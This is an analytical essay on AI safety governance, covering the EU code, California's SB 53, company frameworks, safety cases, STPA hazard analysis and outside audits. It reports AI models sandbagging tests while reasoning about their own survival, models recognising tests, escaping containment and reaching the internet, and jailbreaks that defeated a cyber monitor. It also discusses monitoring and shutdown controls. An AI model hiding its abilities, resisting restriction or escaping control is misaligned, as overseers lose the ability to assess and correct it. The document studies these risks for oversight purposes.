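| Analysis | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | Activity |
| Acceptance | Define measurable risk tiers, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Result, by the developer's own criteria |
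| Mitigation | Add safeguards that withstand people trying to defeat them | Activity and result |
| Model report | Justify the release to the EU's AI Office, normally before it happens | Document |
| Incidents | Track serious incidents and report them | Activity and document |

The code covers risks well. It requires developers to always consider four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to look for others. TEPCO's engineers ran 145 simulations of the earthquakes on an agreed list, but they had no duty to look beyond that list.

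The model report must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification for release. In the staircase safety case, the owner would have to state that the evacuation time assumes the present number of staff. This requirement is one of the best defences in the AI texts against an outdated safety argument, provided that somebody checks the conditions after release.

### What signing the code proves

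A company that signs the code has only promised to follow it. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but under the code's own terms it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A formal European standard would carry more weight, because companies that met it would be legally presumed to comply. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that they meet them.

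Anyone who treats a signature as proof of safety therefore assumes at least that the company does what it promised, that doing so satisfies the law, and that satisfying the law makes the model safe.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, though companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission can demand documents, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This may be its most useful power, because it could produce evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

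### California: write a plan, then follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and decides on release. It must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. All of these duties produce documents, although developers can't honestly write some of them without doing the work they describe.

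The law also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so any activities it promises there become legal duties. But the law doesn't require the model to be safe enough to release, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. Missing a single step of a strict framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less.

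California's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, but would have to commit 300 separate violations in California to face the same maximum.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the reasoning behind SB 53. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies then verify these disclosures. On this view, even a weak framework has some use, because everyone can read it and compare it with others.

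The rules for verification are less developed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers only have to disclose whether they used any. The state can still learn a good deal from incident reports and from employees, whom the law protects if they report dangers. These sources mostly help it check the performance premise, that the company did what it wrote. Coverage and adequacy depend on the company that wrote the framework, whereas an aircraft manufacturer at least has to meet a standard written by a committee.

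New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. CSIS found that all the rules it compared require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluation, which could matter more than anything in the frameworks' wording. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The laws that passed mostly resemble what companies were already doing. Edelman found much the same pattern in employment law, where judges gradually came to treat employers' own practices as compliance.

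### Enforcing promises that no AI law required

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep the document that satisfies California's SB 53 separate from their main safety policy. SB 53 requires them to follow the former, so a more ambitious promise in the main policy may not be directly enforceable. The law still limits what developers can say there, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

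Consumer protection law offers a second route. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important to them, and a published safety promise could qualify. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Like SB 53, this route is weaker against companies that promise very little, because they are hard to accuse of deception, although the commission can also pursue unfair practices.

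### How the duties compare with hazard analysis

OpenAI names two established standards as influences on its legal framework. ISO 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's system for managing AI. Like ISO's food safety standard, it covers the management rather than the product. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Neither sets a maximum acceptable risk. The US Department of Defense standard described earlier is more demanding about hazards and is a better comparison.

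| Part of hazard analysis | Google DeepMind's framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for hazards beyond a fixed list | Promised in general terms | Required | Absent |
| Working out how each hazard could cause harm | Promised | Required | Optional |
| Estimating probability and severity | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Testing whether safeguards work | Promised | Required | Optional |
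| Removing a hazard before adding safeguards against it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Looking again when circumstances change | Promised | Required | Partly required |
| Approval of serious risks from outside the developer | Absent | Absent | Absent |

"Optional" under SB 53 means that the developer must describe its general approach but may choose whether to include this work. If the developer promises the work in its framework, it must do it.

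The EU code contains most of a hazard analysis, and a developer that followed it in substance would do much of what a safety engineer would want. Its largest omission is that it doesn't rank remedies in order of preference, as the military standard does. The standard's first choice is to remove the hazard, which for an AI model might mean leaving material about dangerous viruses out of the training data. A usage policy that forbids making weapons would come near the bottom. The AI texts mention both kinds of measure without ranking them.

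The ability to find software flaws makes a model useful both to people who repair software and to attackers, so removing that ability to eliminate the hazard could also remove much of the product's value. If remedies were ranked by strength, a developer would still have to explain why it had not chosen the stronger one.

The frameworks and codes also don't require anyone outside the company to accept the risk. Under the military standard, the contractor that builds a weapon can't accept a serious risk on the government's behalf, and a representative of the people who will use the weapon has to agree. Britain's offshore operators likewise need their regulator's acceptance. AI companies leave the decision to their own executives or internal committees. The Commission can intervene, but a developer doesn't need its approval to release a model. In June 2026 the US government set up a scheme for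 testing models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part. According to CSIS, OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models in 2023, but none of these laws requires a license.

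## Do AI frameworks and codes invite checkbox compliance?

An AI developer that decides for itself which risks to accept may still assess them honestly. But it may also drift into checkbox compliance, meeting the literal requirements of a framework or code in a way that would look the same whether or not its model was dangerous. Critics have several reasons to expect this, some better than others.

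### Developers write the rules and mark the results

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares AI safety with financial accounts. In the United States, a specialist board overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply. An AI developer writes its own framework, runs the tests and decides whether the results satisfy it.

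Gallagher's examples come from the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' broken promises. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time. That score deserved an independent check because Gujarat's auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just inside the legal limit, though one such result proves nothing by itself.

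Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 the company updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that it had also run additional ones. Relying only on the old evaluations would have repeated the mistake made with Ariane 5, where engineers relied on evidence about an earlier rocket.

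The EU code narrows this freedom but doesn't remove it. A developer must justify the level of risk it accepts, but as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the code leaves discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

### Vague promises are easier to keep

Under California's SB 53, a developer that promised to test its models every three months could face a fine for missing one round, but if it had promised to test "as appropriate", nobody could show that it had missed anything. Gallagher says Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 is much thinner than the company's main policy and sets out tiers of risk with no binding safeguards attached to them.

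Precise promises can also bias a company's judgement of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means stopping work while competitors carry on, everyone in the company has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But the engineers at Chubu Electric, under pressure to restart a nuclear plant, manipulated their earthquake data. Tightening the wording of a framework may therefore lead companies to measure their models less honestly, unless somebody outside the company checks the results.

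### Risks that nobody listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare AI development to crossing a minefield. People crossing one should avoid the mines they can detect and get better at detecting mines, but they also need some protection from mines they can't yet detect. The essay finds that most frameworks try to avoid the known mines but largely lack protection against undetected ones. The three writers think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so they were unlikely to be satisfied with these frameworks, but their criticism doesn't depend on that belief.

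One of their examples is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. OpenAI's framework similarly puts a risk on its main list only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that testers can measure it. Other worrying abilities go on a research list with looser requirements. This keeps the main list manageable, but it can leave out serious dangers that are hard to measure.

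The lists do grow. Google DeepMind's now includes harmful manipulation, and companies that sign the EU code have to look beyond its list.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may be able to hide its abilities by performing worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model for writing software, describes tests by the firm Apollo Research in which the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall.

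Even occasional hiding can make a test much less informative. Suppose a test clears 95% of the models that lack a dangerous ability and only 10% of those that have it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then 9.5. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and successfully hold back, it clears 55% of dangerous models:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

The ratio falls to about 1.7, although the test, the staff and the paperwork are the same as before.

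Under OpenAI's framework, testers must either find a method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. When the company judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts a refusal to answer as a success, so a model can't look harmless by refusing. Counting refusals this way doesn't help when the model gives a plausible wrong answer.

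### Methods that last for months

Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI added to or revised its cybersecurity tests in five system cards, while the committee behind the software standard for airliners revised it three times in thirty years. Frequent changes are necessary when models improve quickly, but they leave little time to find out whether a test works before the next one replaces it.

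On 12 October 2026 the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, published a statement on the same problem, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute said that progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. If a framework concentrates its checks just before release, they would therefore come too late for some of these risks, even if the company followed the framework faithfully.

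### How twelve frameworks scored

The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its examples may not be typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company was scored from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave four broad areas equal weight. Two of them did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

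| Area | Median company | Best company | Best clauses from all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The totals are low partly because the companies were scored against criteria that the researchers call aspirational. The scores on individual criteria are more informative. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of risk. None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the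 tricks that get a model past its protections. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The frameworks were better at describing who decides than what would make the decision right. That could be because companies were writing for an auditor, but a more innocent explanation is that a company can borrow a decision procedure from a bank or an airline, whereas nobody has a mature method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

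The assessment grades only documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. A company also earns credit under the criteria for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything.

The ranking depends on this focus. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

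A company could score three times the median by copying its competitors' best clauses, without changing its models. If a regulator or an investor used the score as a target, some companies would probably do that.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

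The argument is about one entry in a table in the framework. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the entry requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by the company's own staff. It sets no further condition. The next column explains the danger, that a model might get past OpenAI's monitoring, but the explanation begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

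OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI explained this reading and promised to clarify the wording.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the condition appears only in the explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. OpenAI's reading makes some engineering sense, since a model that soon loses track of what it is doing would struggle to sabotage anything for long. But OpenAI could have clarified the requirement before it had a model that might fall under it.

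OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied instead on substitutes and its experts' judgement. For cybersecurity, it had assumed the worst because it couldn't rule the ability out, yet for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as sufficient reason not to. But the system card itself reported signs of improved "long-horizon autonomy" in the cyber tests, and a US government testing centre found the model still making progress after tens of hours.

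The company did have some protection. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against misalignment.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from a test environment and reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the disputed safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The breach shows why OpenAI needed a good way to test for long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it, because different models were involved.

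The breach started another argument about wording. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development of a model that reaches "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models in the breach had reached that level. But part of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws in this case might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

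No official finding has settled the February allegation. At the time, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office later announced one into the Hugging Face breach (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November it sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

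By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the reports related to the work behind them, but his remark about culture doesn't establish that any particular report was wrong. OpenAI's reply was equally general, but the company has made at least one specific change. When preparing to release its Astra model, it said it was now monitoring the model for risky actions and misalignment during training and evaluation as well as in use, and that its security staff review and interrupt the model when an alarm goes off.

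### A framework that changed a release

GPT-5.3-Codex is also good evidence for the other side. OpenAI started from harm when designing its cyber tests, much as a hazard analysis would. It studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm, found that each had required three skills, and chose a test for each skill: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold on all three tests, and it solved 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

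OpenAI treated the model as High under the framework and restricted access, although it had no definitive proof that the model was dangerous. It also knew that its tests left things out, such as active defenders on the simulated networks. Users had to log in to reach the advanced cyber abilities, and those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. An automated monitor checked conversations on cybersecurity, and the company sent some risky traffic to a weaker model.

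These restrictions inconvenienced paying customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught about 89% of the responses it should have, but roughly three out of four responses it flagged were acceptable. A company that only wanted its paperwork in order would have little reason to accept so many false alarms. OpenAI might have restricted the model anyway, for fear of bad publicity, but the system card records each step from the test results to the rating to the restrictions.

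The restrictions could be bypassed. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on 78% of the harmful requests in a test set when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection made the release acceptable. Outsiders can challenge that judgement only because OpenAI published the numbers.

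Probably the best argument for frameworks is that outsiders can check a company against them. The Midas Project had no access to the model or to OpenAI's offices, but it found the mismatch by comparing two public documents. Nobody could have done that with the Nimrod safety case when the full version was available only from a single computer terminal.

Some people also defend letting developers write their own rules. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy writer, who argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. The five revisions to OpenAI's cyber tests support this argument, but only for the choice of tests. A law that prescribed the April 2025 version would have been out of date by the summer. Legislators could still require a developer to define its thresholds before it has a model to release, and to publish any change with the reasons for it.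 xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them.

### How far Nimrod and Fukushima apply

The Nimrod's safety case stated that a compartment had fire protection that it did not have. In August 2026 several American states described a similar problem with the environment from which OpenAI's models escaped. They wrote in a joint letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that this environment was "secure and isolated" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, while anyone who looked inside the aircraft could have seen that there was no extinguisher. But OpenAI was testing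 how well the models could attack computer systems, so it had good reason to expect them to find such a flaw.

The comparison with the Nimrod is limited because no AI model has a similar service history. Engineers believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had already released GPT-5.6 by July, so one model's record is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI did write in its 2025 framework that the models' own limitations had, until then, given it confidence that they were safe to release. Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, the framework also included a warning that this would soon stop being true.

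Aviation has learned which rules matter by investigating accidents over decades and revising the rules. AI developers don't have a long enough record to learn which parts of a framework matter this way, so a company may faithfully follow a useless clause for years before anyone finds out.

An AI framework's list of tracked risks has the same weakness as TEPCO's list of earthquakes. But TEPCO could say it had followed its industry's agreed method, while AI developers have no settled standard of that kind. The AI Security Institute hopes to develop best practice with them that could later inform formal standards, and says it doesn't want to impose requirements. For now, when a developer says it complied, it mostly means it followed its own document, which should impress people less than TEPCO's answer did. A formal standard would fix some of the vagueness, but it would also give developers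 a more respectable reason to ignore worrying findings of their own.

OpenAI handled the two doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex differently. It restricted the model over cybersecurity while still unsure, whereas TEPCO failed to act under uncertainty when its own simulations showed water flooding the plant. But OpenAI released the model despite its doubt about long-range autonomy and said it was working on better tests, which is closer to TEPCO's request for further study.

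## Can AI safety cases and outside audits do better?

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was mostly about the wording of a table. A safety case would have required OpenAI to give evidence that the model could not act on its own long enough to do serious harm, and critics could then have challenged that evidence.

Researchers began proposing safety cases for AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The UK's AI Security Institute began working on safety cases the same year, and its researchers have since drafted sample arguments. A developer making an "inability" argument claims that the model can't do the harmful thing at all, while one making a "control" argument claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

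### What OpenAI now asks for

On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from an environment meant to contain it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and it added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the written argument has to cover:

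- **Training.** The team checks its data and repairs exercises in which a model can score well by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- **Containment.** Several layers of isolation surround the model, and testers keep trying to break through them. The company keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of bad behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm by a deadline, the training run stops automatically.

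Another team member then writes a dissent report, pointing out flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run.

The dissent report is a good idea for the same reason that Hawkins asks writers to look for defeaters while they can still change the design. The vetoes may add less than they seem to. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of missing a fatal flaw. If they look independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they rely on the dissent report, they will all miss it whenever the report omits it. OpenAI also makes the leaders of a training run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety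 case seriously, but perhaps also to keep bad news out of it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

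| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | On the staff's ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Wherever customers use it | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

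The move from research to internal use looks like the weakest point. OpenAI accepts that alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, can't yet prevent harm by itself during training. Before staff use a model outside containment, the company tests how aligned it is and how easy it is to monitor. The safety argument therefore starts to depend on these tests just as the model leaves containment, and a model that recognises tests could pass them without being aligned or easy to monitor. OpenAI still monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage.

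Some of the new claims are about the system itself, and an outsider could check them. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the September incident, monitors noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job didn't stop until about two and a half hours after that. The switch was not the main cause of this delay, and a rule about unacknowledged alarms probably wouldn't have helped either, because somebody had responded. Jobs now stop automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which would have helped but covers only one kind of danger.

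Some evidence suggests that internal objections can change what OpenAI does. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The guidelines came out the same day, so the delay shows only that bad news could still stop a release, not that written safety cases work.

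### Arguments written for release day

Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026, thought that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In the proposals they surveyed, a developer typically tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it can release the model. They contrasted this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

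One of their examples is a sample argument that includes the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The argument goes directly from the claim to the evidence without explaining why the evidence is enough. To explain this, the writers would have to deal with awkward possibilities, such as a model that hides what it can do.

Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases written just before release could become "paper safety", as the Nimrod's did. They don't think the researchers intend this, and they credit them with rigorous test methods.

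They instead propose starting with a risk assessment and continuing it throughout the system's life. Developers would identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, control and monitor the hazards, and record the results. The safety case would then explain what this work established. Their two example hazards are a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

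Starting early allows stronger remedies, such as leaving material on dangerous viruses out of the training data. A developer could also ask, before choosing a new design, whether people will still be able to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines answer part of this criticism, because they require an argument before a training run begins or continues. But they apply to reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the model has learned from a vast amount of text, when it is too late to leave any of that text out.

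Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm honest reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. They think Greenblatt has noticed the same fault in AI safety cases as they have, and that it comes from doing safety cases badly.

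They are probably right about what a good safety case is, but this doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. A company trying to sell a model while competitors are close behind has a strong reason to make its safety case badly, whatever the textbooks recommend. Publishing the evidence separately from the argument would help, since readers who distrust the company's conclusion could still use its test results to reach their own. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

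### Looking for commands that could go wrong

A safety case can only deal with hazards that somebody has found, no matter when it begins. AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found no systematic method described in them.

Engineers in aviation, cars, railways and defence use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how commands could cause harm even if every part works. Most older methods focus on how a part could fail. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

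An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who controls what, including the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. The analyst asks four questions about every command, then works out what could cause each danger found this way.

This table applies the four questions to an order to halt a training run, with hypothetical answers.

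| When could the command be dangerous? | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| When nobody gives it | The monitor misses the behaviour, so nobody knows there is a reason to halt |
| When somebody gives it | The halt also switches off a monitor that investigators need |
| When it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff spend hours checking before they order the halt |
| When it lasts too long or ends too soon | A manager restarts the run before anyone has found the cause |

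The third answer resembles what happened in September. An engineer who examined only the switch would have asked whether it worked and how fast. An engineer using STPA would also have asked when somebody would decide to use it, and what that person would need to know first. STPA might also have helped with the Nimrod, where the relief valve and the hot duct may both have worked as designed.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. That conclusion comes from one worked example, so it doesn't show how often STPA would find something important. Some practical evidence comes from Google, where only two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns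 service failures, not dangerous AI.

STPA can start from an incomplete list, as TEPCO's tsunami simulations did. Mylius took the hazards in the example from an existing analysis of threats and then looked for their causes. The method also treats an AI model as one component of a larger system and doesn't explain what happens inside the model. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside tests of models' abilities, to check what those tests and the companies' emergency procedures cover.

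Mylius also expects language models to do more of the analysis as they improve. This makes sense for a method that produces long tables, but a developer should probably not ask a model to list the ways it could escape control itself.

### How deep an audit goes

A developer that does its own hazard analysis can leave out inconvenient hazards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. The auditors would also assess each company as a whole, because a model can do harm before its release. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes.

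| Level | What the auditor does | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet |
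| 4 | Checks continuously and can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. They may need to examine the inner workings of models, details of how the company trains them, records of its computing use, and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff. Some material is too sensitive to copy, so a few members of the audit team might read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

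The labels would be useful even if audits got no better. A company can say that outsiders tested its model without making clear what they saw. Readers who saw a Level 1 label would know that the auditor had mostly accepted the company's claims without checking them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work as assessors inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

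Critics say the access is much narrower than that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack, although the company's own models can once staff start using them. Apollo Research says that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

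That last restriction is worrying because insiders exposed the false earthquake data at Hamaoka, and insiders at Boeing raised doubts that never reached the regulator. An employee with a similar concern at OpenAI may not want the company to hear about it first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

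### Who audits, against what, and who pays

The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026 leaves open who would audit AI developers, what standard they would use and who would pay. Pollution audits in Gujarat became far more accurate after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, which suggests that these details can determine whether an audit is reliable.

OpenAI chose its own assessors, as the Gujarat factories originally did. Its rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money. Some co-authors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they know the practical problems but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

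Gujarat's central fund for paying auditors would be fairly easy to copy by charging every large developer a fee. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but there are only a few leading AI developers and not many organisations able to audit them. An auditor who annoyed one developer would soon have to deal with it again, perhaps when looking for a job. The European Commission can appoint its own experts, which avoids part of this problem because the developer doesn't choose them. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

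Deciding what to audit against is the hardest of the three questions. Gujarat's auditors could compare a chimney reading with a legal limit, and a second team could measure the same chimney. Cotra warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly disprove. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to do well on them.

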